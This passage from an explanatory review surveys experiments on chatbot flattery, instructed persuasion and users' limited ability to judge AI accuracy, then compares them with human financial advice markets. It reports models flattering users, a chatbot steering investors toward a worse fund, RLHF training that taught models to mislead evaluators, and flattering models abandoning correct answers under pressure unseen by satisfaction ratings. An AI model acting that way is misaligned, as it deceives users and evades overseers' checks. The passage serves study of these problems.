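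However, people valued specificity more than flattery. When Kirk and colleagues held the other traits and the length of the conversation constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 points for sycophancy and 1.11 for friendliness.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much flattery contributed. The increase in sycophancy would account for 0.50 × 2.25, or about 1.1 rating points, and the increase in specificity for 0.46 × 4.88, or about 2.2 points. These are about a fifth and two-fifths, respectively, of the personalised model's 5.78-point lead. If bids followed the same proportions, the extra flattery would be worth about eight cents of the $0.43.

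This estimate could easily be wrong. Kirk and colleagues related the traits to ratings rather than bids, although in 72% of cases people bid the most for the model they rated highest. The relationship also may not be causal, since some conversations may lead the AI to agree more and be more enjoyable for other reasons.

Participants also tended to prefer longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant preferring it. The tuned models gave longer answers, and controlling for length removed much of the advantage of the model tuned on everyone's ratings, but the personalised model kept a significant lead.

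The bids were also hypothetical. Participants' behaviour matched their stated preferences only loosely. They messaged their preferred model first, or wrote to it the most, in roughly 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the $0.43 premium shows that people liked the tuned model more, not that its advice was better. Specific advice isn't necessarily reliable, because it can include invented statistics.

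### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion. Each of their 1,510 American participants completed ten of thirty decision tasks. Before each decision, participants had no AI conversation, talked to a chatbot with ordinary instructions, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

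The ordinary chatbot still improved people's decisions. On tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without a conversation, a small improvement that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th. The chatbot also narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

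This is likely because a chatbot can take the user's side and still mention something the user had overlooked. People who pay for a mildly sycophantic AI may therefore be paying for useful advice, and an overseer shouldn't treat all flattery as a sign of unreliability.

The more sycophantic version didn't bring people's choices significantly closer together than having no conversation did. It also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary version did, though not every analysis found a significant difference. Yet it made people more certain that their decisions were right. If users judged an adviser by how confident it made them feel, they should have preferred the sycophantic version.

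Users rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They also asked for the same chatbot again 1.5 percentage points less often, compared with an average of 65%. The margin of error on that last difference is about 1.6 points either way, so it could be chance, but anything more than a very slight preference for extra flattery is unlikely. Usefulness ratings fell more than enjoyment ratings, which suggests that people may have missed the lost information more than they minded the praise.

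Participants asked to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points, almost four times the effect of extra flattery. A developer might therefore gain more users by building a better model than a more flattering one. The result doesn't show that people were responding to accuracy, though, because the two models also differ in style.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version in the experiment. They found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024.

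Competing companies would presumably keep adding flattery if users always wanted more of it, but they may have other reasons to hold back, such as the bad publicity over a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Models might also have become more flattering about people's private lives, which the messages would not show because they were about economic decisions.

### Why the studies disagree

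The simplest explanation is that the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutral and challenging responses. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of flattery with the ordinary amount. People could want an AI to be fairly agreeable without wanting it to be more agreeable than it already is.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was objective, one had no special instructions about style, and two were flattering, one mildly and the other strongly. Each of the 200 participants talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

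People liked the objective version least, and it agreed with them less than the ordinary version did. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two flattering versions agreed with people more than the ordinary one did, but neither scored significantly higher.

The experiment had only about 50 people for each version, so it could have missed differences of up to about a quarter of a point, and it couldn't have detected effects as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann measured. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. They told the objective version to be respectful, but it may still have seemed cold. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one experiment, and their results suggest that agreement matters more than tone, at least in personal disputes.

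Naveed and Fain also ran two tests of the four versions on factual questions. In one, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. In the other, which used different, harder questions, the user expressed no opinion.

| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
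| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

An overseer who saw only the satisfaction scores would rank the most reliable version last and would have almost no warning that the strongly flattering version gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. A standard knowledge test would not reveal the problem either, because all four versions did about equally well when the user had no opinion.

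However, the people who rated these versions never saw them get a fact wrong, because they were discussing policy questions, which have no agreed answer. Users who caught the strongly flattering version abandoning a correct answer might have rated it much lower. Naveed and Fain therefore say their results don't show that people knowingly prefer less accurate answers.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. An example shows how this could reconcile the studies. Suppose users are happiest when 65% of a chatbot's points support them, and any other level carries a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 65%. A neutral chatbot at 50% is 15 percentage points away, so its penalty is 225. The penalty is 9 for the ordinary chatbot at 62% and 144 for the more sycophantic one at 77%. These users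 would choose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, as most people did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They would also choose the ordinary chatbot over the sycophantic one, as people did slightly more often in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

Developers tune models on what users prefer, which could have brought current models close to the level of sycophancy users like most. The tuning in *PRISM-X* increased both sycophancy and approval, as it would if the base model had started below that level.

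People also differ in how much flattery they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions about ChatGPT in which some users complained that its praise made its feedback meaningless. Others valued the validation and felt it had helped their mental health. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45% of people preferred the neutral or challenging version. A company could satisfy both groups by offering each user their preferred style, but the users who most want agreement would get the most of it.

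The subject of the conversation might also affect how much users want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly used economic decisions, many with real money at stake, while the studies by Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. used personal problems. In the bidding model, the pleasure of agreement counts for less as the stakes rise, so people should want less flattery when a mistake would cost them money. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects on choices closer to people's identity.

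But the subject of the conversation probably isn't the main explanation. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred the tuned models about equally whether they were discussing their emotional wellbeing, a controversial issue or anything they liked. Naveed and Fain found that people clearly disliked the objective version in discussions of public policy, where nobody had a personal quarrel to defend. Still, none of these studies measured demand for the same chatbots in both personal conflicts and economic tasks, so the subject could explain part of the difference.

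Another possibility is that people say they like flattery but choose differently when their choice has consequences. Only Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a choice that could have consequences. But their participants also favoured the less sycophantic version in ratings that had no consequences. If consequences explained the disagreement, those ratings should have favoured flattery.

Participants' choices also had little more consequence than answers to a survey question. Each choice had a 1% chance of counting, and even then it affected only one conversation of about three minutes. Nobody in these experiments spent their own money on a more or less flattering AI, so how much people would actually pay for flattery is still unknown.

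### What users think they are getting

People who knowingly pay for encouragement from an AI may be getting good value, but those who mistake the encouragement for accuracy are overpaying for advice. The studies give mixed evidence about which is more common.

Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that users can tell the difference. In an experiment with 391 people, those who discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic AI rated it higher than others rated the neutral AI for emotional support, for recognising their strengths, and for making them feel certain about what to do. The two AIs got similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. In the bidding model, flattery seems to have raised h without changing q much.

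Other results suggest that flattery can also make AI seem more reliable. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw the approving AI as more capable, though perhaps only because the alternative had told them they were wrong. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the ordinary chatbot more than the objective one, even though the ordinary one was more likely to abandon a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2026 study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattering language increased trust. Users watching for compliments could easily miss this kind of sycophancy.

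People also seem to have trouble recognising when an AI is taking their side. Cheng and colleagues report that some participants described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair". In the earlier version of their paper, 7% of people who had used the approving AI mentioned its objectivity in their comments, compared with 8% of those who had used the critical one. Both AIs had instructions to reach a verdict regardless of what the user told them.

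In a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. User ratings of fairness could therefore favor chatbots that agree with the user.

Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together, validating the user and presenting one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversations mainly because of the validation, but their views became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts. If this holds for other kinds of advice, a chatbot could present both sides and still keep most of what users enjoy about it.

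## Experiments on whether users can tell accurate AI advice from persuasive AI advice

A chatbot can seem more reliable than it is even if it never flatters users. It may argue well enough for a wrong answer to convince the user. It may also display surface cues, which are features that users take as signs of accuracy, such as length, confident wording or a list of citations. These cues can make it seem more reliable even to a user who doesn't follow the argument. Training can strengthen both effects, because if developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, it may learn to argue better or display more cues without becoming more accurate.

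These causes need different remedies. A developer could make a surface cue informative, for example by training a chatbot to sound confident only when it is probably right. That would not stop a company from instructing its chatbot to argue for a bad product.

### How well people recognise wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge AI answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose a mix of academic exam and trivia questions that the models got right between 50% and 63% of the time.

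Participants could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and this was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

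The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2, which are all old now. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to spot. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, so they could judge an answer only by its explanation, as people who need advice often have to.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that people were similarly poor at telling accurate medical advice from inaccurate advice. They had GPT-3, an even older model, answer patients' questions from an online health service, and four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a mixture of AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing which was which.

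| Answer | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Share of ratings that called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 4.26 | 95% |
| AI, inaccurate | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% |

Given how widely the trust ratings varied, a random accurate AI answer would beat a random inaccurate one only about 56% of the time.

But the physicians' ratings are an unreliable measure of accuracy. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse. Physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, but six others who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been fine, in which case the participants were better at judging accuracy than they appeared.

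As with the bids for the diagram-drawing tool, averaging over enough people can make up for their weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference between advisers may be small. For example, one adviser might be right 90% of the time and another 60%. If people's confidence follows a bell curve and separates right from wrong answers as weakly as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the better adviser's average rating will be only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Anything that raises confidence in the worse adviser's answers by that much, whether right or wrong, will erase the difference.

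### Length, citations and human involvement

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the AI's explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They picked out the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a statement of how sure the AI was.

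Those statements also strongly affected trust. People trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". The researchers had varied the wording independently of whether the answers were right, so it gave participants no information about accuracy. People buying weight estimates from human advisers made a similar mistake when they favoured the more confident ones.

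Citations should be a better cue, because users can check them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people could put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, as in *PRISM-X*, and answers with more citations.

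For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI system read the cited web pages and judge whether each one supported the claim it was attached to. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

This doesn't prove that irrelevant citations win votes, because answers with many citations may also cover more ground, which voters may have liked. Some mismatches were also subtle, such as a claim that went slightly beyond the cited page. Still, if most voters had checked the citations, answers with irrelevant ones should have done noticeably worse. Voters can see the number of citations at a glance, but they have to open and read a page to check one.

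A cue can also come from the people around the AI. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI predicted which borrowers would default, with 73% accuracy in tests. Twenty-seven bankers then saw the AI's risk ratings and made their own recommendations. They changed some of the advice, but its accuracy did not change significantly. For the ten loans later shown to customers, the AI alone and the AI with a banker each made seven correct recommendations.

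The experiment had 137 customers, according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work. Customers followed the advice more closely when told that a banker had worked on it with the AI, especially for riskier loans. They followed it about as closely when the researchers mentioned only the banker. This suggests that customers weren't reasoning that a banker and an AI would catch each other's mistakes. A further online experiment traced the effect to emotional trust rather than beliefs about accuracy.

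The customers gained from this trust because the advice was worth following. But a banker's involvement would presumably have made them follow worse advice more closely too. If a bank charged extra for that involvement, customers might pay even though the advice was no more accurate. Some might consider the reassurance worth the money, as users of a flattering chatbot might.

The experiment was an imperfect test of the banker's effect because the two sets of recommendations differed on two of the ten loans, though the researchers adjusted for this. Human involvement also doesn't always make advice more appealing. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Christoph Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

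### When a chatbot argues for the worse choice

Greubel and colleagues tested persuasion directly with a decision that had a provably correct answer. Participants first chose how much of their income to invest in a fund, from 15 to 100 units in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

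Which provider is better depends only on the size of each payment, because any rise or fall in the index multiplies both results equally. A is better below about 67 units, and B is better above that. After fees, a payment of 45 units leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B. A payment of 100 units leaves 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B.

Some investors could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for advice, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Others got advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider.

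| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Member of the public | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Each figure in the first three rows is based on about 300 investors, but the study included only 200 professionals in total, so the comparison with professionals is less certain.

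Participants resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice. Without advice, 36% would have chosen the worse provider. The neutral chatbot corrected about 65% of these mistakes when it promoted the better provider, and misled about 46% of the people who would have chosen correctly when it promoted the worse one. Advisers from the public corrected 45% and misled 23%. Both kinds of adviser were therefore about 20 percentage points more persuasive when they promoted the better provider, but the chatbot was more persuasive than the public advisers whichever provider it promoted.

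Disclosing a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that their choice of provider could earn a bonus for another participant, who played the bank, but they didn't know which provider would trigger it, so they couldn't tell which recommendations to distrust. More specific disclosure may not help much either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Francesco Salvi and others in which explicit labels on sponsored products didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to promote them.

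Users were somewhat more satisfied when the advice was better. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit. But 3.75 is still a fairly good rating for a chatbot that nearly doubled the rate of mistakes, and an overseer who had no other ratings for comparison might see no reason for concern.

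When the researchers asked the same model which provider was better without telling it to promote either, it chose correctly 99% of the time, so testing its ability would not have revealed the problem. The bad advice came from its instructions, which an overseer would have to inspect separately.

Given the average growth of the index, choosing the worse provider in this experiment cost investors at most about nine pence, so many may have decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort. People choosing a real pension might check more carefully, but they might also find real fees harder to compare.

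### Facts as a means of persuasion

Greubel and colleagues told their chatbot what to promote but didn't specify how to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, using an AI system they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

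Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling stories and appealing to people's moral values, which researchers had often recommended, worked less well.

The AI's factual claims were less accurate when it made more of them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it used the information strategy, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. With the information strategy, people therefore heard nine or ten false claims instead of about two, and they were more likely to be persuaded.

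Across all the experiments, the researchers found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. When they told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to how much evidence they heard, with too little regard for whether it was true. A large number of facts can thus work as a surface cue, just as a large number of citations can.

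Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A chatbot's effect on users therefore doesn't show whether it is more persuasive because it is a better model or because it was instructed to include many facts.

These conversations were about politics. Participants hadn't asked for advice and lost nothing by being wrong. But a month after they talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained.

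### Training that rewards approval

In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot was told to persuade. A more worrying possibility is that models learn to mislead people from ordinary preference tuning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early test of whether this happens with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference tuning.

The researchers asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after this training, and compared their judgments with the true answers. People approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24% on questions about reading passages and by 18% on programming problems. The programming result is more surprising, because users can usually test code more easily than other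 advice.

Later work supports part of this concern. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method rewarded persuasion rather than approval, and the loss of accuracy was small.

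The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion. Training a model on conversations that persuaded users therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on the training method, and perhaps on the quality of the examples.

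A much larger difference appeared between two commercial versions of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the training OpenAI did after the model's initial training on text. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so the comparison can't show whether rewards for approval were responsible. It does show that an update can make a chatbot both more convincing and less accurate, at least when the chatbot is used to persuade.

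In *PRISM-X*, tuning on people's ratings also made answers longer, and the extra length alone could make a model seem more reliable, even if nobody intended that effect.

### What helps people tell the difference

People rely less on bad AI advice when mistakes cost them money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

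In one of the experiments, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% when nothing was at stake, but raised participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. With the AI, they almost never declined to answer, compared with 17% of the time without it.

Other participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for participants without this incentive, and got 17% of the answers right instead of 10%. In the next experiment, where the researchers reminded participants of the incentive before every question, it reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. When the advice appeared automatically, the incentive raised correct answers from 7% to 14%.

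In the last two of these experiments, payment did not affect the accuracy of people without AI, so the improvement probably came from trusting the AI less rather than thinking harder about films. This fits the earlier bidding model, in which accuracy matters more to users as the stakes rise.

Even so, participants requested this advice far too often. In the experiment with reminders, those with access to the AI requested its advice for three-quarters of the questions. They got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without access lost only about 3 cents, so an informed user would have paid up to 33 cents to avoid the advice.

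Participants' trust in the AI may have been reasonable, since AI models can answer many questions about films and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked ones that this model got wrong. Almost all the advice was bad, which also limits what the experiments can show. Participants with money at stake may have become more suspicious of AI in general, and would then have rejected good advice too. To show that financial incentives help people tell good advice from bad, an experiment would have to include both and find that people mainly reject the bad advice.

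*Search Arena* offers some evidence that users can tell which answers are more accurate. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. In 544 comparisons on a general chat site, with citations hidden, users had no significant overall preference. But they preferred the version with web search when they were looking up facts, which is where searching should help most. Answer length also affected their preferences less than half as much on these questions as it did overall. Users may be better at judging answers to short factual questions, although they may also have been responding to the precise names, dates and figures that a web search tends to supply.

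Knowledge of the subject seems to offer limited protection against misleading advice. Greubel and colleagues found that 88% of investors for whom provider B was better chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot argued for the other provider. These investors had higher financial literacy on average, but they may not have been especially expert. Many probably picked the lower percentage fee, a rule that happened to give them the right answer. Among investors for whom the rule gave the wrong answer, only 28% chose correctly without advice. A chatbot could talk people out of a rule of thumb more easily than out of a calculation they understood.

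A more promising approach is to make the AI's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from their second experiment. They kept only the cases in which the AI's answer was worded as sure when its internal confidence was high, somewhat sure when it was moderate and not sure when it was low. With all three models, people then estimated the AI's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who used this approach in a real product would have to accept that the chatbot would sometimes sound less impressive.

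Being better able to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice didn't help participants choose more correct answers on the exam questions, because few of them knew enough to improve on the AI. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can postpone the decision or ask a better adviser.

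## What markets for human advice reward

Unlike the participants in these experiments, buyers of human advice have had decades to learn what an adviser is worth, and have often risked their savings. If experience and higher stakes are enough to make people pay more for accurate advice, better-paid fund managers, stock analysts, financial advisers and pundits should have better track records.

### Investment funds

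Investors in a managed fund pay a percentage of their investment each year to have someone choose shares for them. They should be able to choose well, because funds publish their returns and anyone can compare them with an index fund, which cheaply copies the whole market. If fees reflected skill, a fund that charged one percentage point more would also earn about one point more before fees.

In *The Relation between Price and Performance in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Gil-Bazo and Ruiz-Verdú (2009) found that equity funds that performed worse before fees charged higher fees. The fees can't have caused the poor performance, because the researchers measured performance before deducting fees. They explain the pattern as a pricing strategy that works when some investors respond less to performance than others.

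Suppose a good managed fund earns 7% a year before fees, a poor one earns 6%, and an index fund earns 5.8% after fees. A hundred alert investors each put $10,000 in whichever fund will earn them the most after fees. Another hundred don't compare funds and will pay fees of up to 2%. Fifty of them hold the good managed fund and fifty hold the poor one.

- The good fund can charge just under 1.2% and still beat the index fund. It then has 150 customers and collects about $18,000 a year, compared with $10,000 if it charged 2% and kept only the 50 inattentive ones.
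- The poor fund would have to charge less than 0.2% to win the alert investors, which would bring in less than $3,000. It does better by charging 2% to its 50 inattentive customers and collecting $10,000.

The worse fund has the higher price, even though half the investors know which fund is better, but the better fund has the higher total income.

Real funds seem to follow a similar pattern. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) measured skill as the extra return a fund earns before fees, multiplied by the amount of money it manages. It found that differences in skill lasted for up to ten years and that investors put more money into the better funds. These funds collected more in total fees, and a fund's current fee income was strongly correlated with its future performance. Part of this correlation may come from the measure, because fee income and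 measured skill both depend on the fund's size. If the typical fund beats its benchmark at all before fees, larger funds will tend to score higher on both.

Investors don't necessarily benefit from finding a good fund manager. As a fund grows, its manager runs out of good opportunities, and its percentage return falls towards that of other funds. A chatbot's answers don't get worse in this way when more people use it, so users who find a better one can keep the advantage.

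High fees may still be some evidence of skill. *Do Funds Make More When They Trade More?* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2014) found that funds did better after they had traded more, especially small funds with high fees. This suggests that expensive managers are better at spotting opportunities. But a fund can time its trades well and still do worse overall than a cheaper one.

### Stock analysts

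Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings, and everyone finds out within months who was right. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied forecasts that 12,336 analysts at 619 firms made between 1983 and 2000. They ranked the analysts covering each stock by accuracy, converted the ranks into scores from 0 to 100 and averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They had no data on pay, so they measured reward by whether analysts moved to or from the ten most prestigious firms, where pay could exceed $15 million a year.

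| Analyst's record over three years | Yearly chance of moving up to a top firm | Yearly chance of moving down from one |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all experienced analysts | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Most accurate tenth | 1.1 points higher | 2.5 points lower |
| Least accurate tenth | 1.4 points lower | 4.8 points higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 2.5 points higher | 3.2 points lower |

Accuracy helped analysts' careers, although the most accurate analysts' 2.5-point lower risk of moving down could be due to chance. Optimism, meaning forecasting higher earnings than other analysts did, also helped, even after adjusting for accuracy. Its estimated effect on promotion was about twice that of top accuracy, but the estimates are too rough to establish that optimism mattered more. Optimistic analysts tended to be slightly less accurate because the average forecast was already too high.

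The employers probably knew which analysts were accurate, but they had a reason to pay for optimism. Brokers earn commissions when clients buy shares, and investment banks earn fees when companies hire them to sell new shares, so an optimistic analyst brings in business. In the reputation models, by contrast, a buyer who wants only the truth can reward pandering by mistake.

Brokerage firms were more willing to overlook analysts' errors when more business was at stake. Among analysts who followed no companies that their own firm had recently brought to market, a poor record clearly raised the chance of moving to a less prestigious firm. Hong and Kubik estimate that this penalty disappeared once such companies made up about a tenth of an analyst's stocks. About five-sixths of the penalty also disappeared during the stock market boom after 1995. Chance alone would produce each result about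 one time in thirteen, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both are consistent with the firms' conflict of interest.

Fame also protected analysts with poor records. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls fund managers and names the best analysts "All-Americans". A 1992 study by Scott Stickel, cited by Hong and Kubik, found that these analysts forecast more accurately than others. But for analysts who had made the list the year before, a poor record didn't raise the chance of moving down, as it did for others. An overseer could therefore learn something about an adviser's accuracy from how the adviser became famous, but much less from the adviser still being famous.

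Employers do seem to have allowed for how hard an analyst's stocks were to predict. Accuracy predicted analysts' careers only when Hong and Kubik compared analysts who covered the same stocks. An analyst's average error across all stocks had no clear effect, presumably because some companies are harder to predict than others. The same allowance matters for AI, since a chatbot that gets harder questions will make more mistakes than an equally good one that gets easier questions.

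*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* describes something closer to flattery. Analysts who cover banks sometimes forecast the earnings of a bank that might later hire them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank tended to be relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which would make it easier for the bank to beat expectations. Analysts didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to employ them. Analysts with more of this bias were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

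The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement in which US regulators made large investment firms separate their research from their investment banking. The reform addressed one incentive analysts had to please others, and they may have responded more to another.

### Financial advisers

People who get personal financial advice have much worse feedback on its quality than employers have on their analysts' work. A client whose savings grow by 5% in a good year may be pleased without knowing that a cheap index fund would have earned 8%.

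*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested how advisers respond to clients' mistaken beliefs by sending them trained auditors who posed as clients. Some auditors had a portfolio that chased recent high returns, a common mistake that leads to more trading and more income for advisers. Others held too much of one company's stock, or had a sensible portfolio of low-fee index funds. The advisers encouraged return-chasing and promoted managed funds with higher fees, even to auditors who had the index funds.

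The advisers agreed with clients when it made them money and argued when it didn't. They argued against index funds, which they would have praised if they had only been telling clients what they wanted to hear. A test for agreement alone would have missed this self-interested disagreement, and clients couldn't take disagreement as a sign of independence either.

Policymakers in several countries have tried to improve financial advice by banning commissions or requiring advisers to put clients first. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) suggests these reforms may help less than policymakers hope. The study covers more than 4,000 advisers at two Canadian firms and almost 500,000 of their clients between 1999 and 2013. Unusually, its data also show how most of the advisers invested their own money.

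The advisers followed their own bad advice. They chased returns, traded often and bought expensive managed funds. Yearly costs averaged 2.43% in their own portfolios and 2.36% in their clients'. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they should have for the risks they took. That is about C$1,700 a year on the average client account of C$55,300.

Linnainmaa and colleagues considered whether advisers bought these funds just to persuade clients to do the same. But clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser revealed it, and advisers kept investing in much the same way after they left the industry, so they apparently believed their own advice. The paper contrasts them with estate agents, citing research by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, who found that agents keep their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell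 them for more.

The advisers worked as franchisees, so, as Linnainmaa and colleagues point out, the market determined who could attract enough clients to survive. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being in business a year later, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. An adviser could therefore be very likely to stay in business in a group whose average client was losing 3 points a year, though these rates don't show whether better advisers attracted more clients.

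Clients may have stayed partly because the loss was hard to detect. Suppose a client's returns trail the benchmark by an average of 3 points a year, but the gap typically varies by 8 points from year to year. After five years, about one in five such clients would still be ahead of the benchmark. Even clients who checked every year could disagree about whether they had a good adviser.

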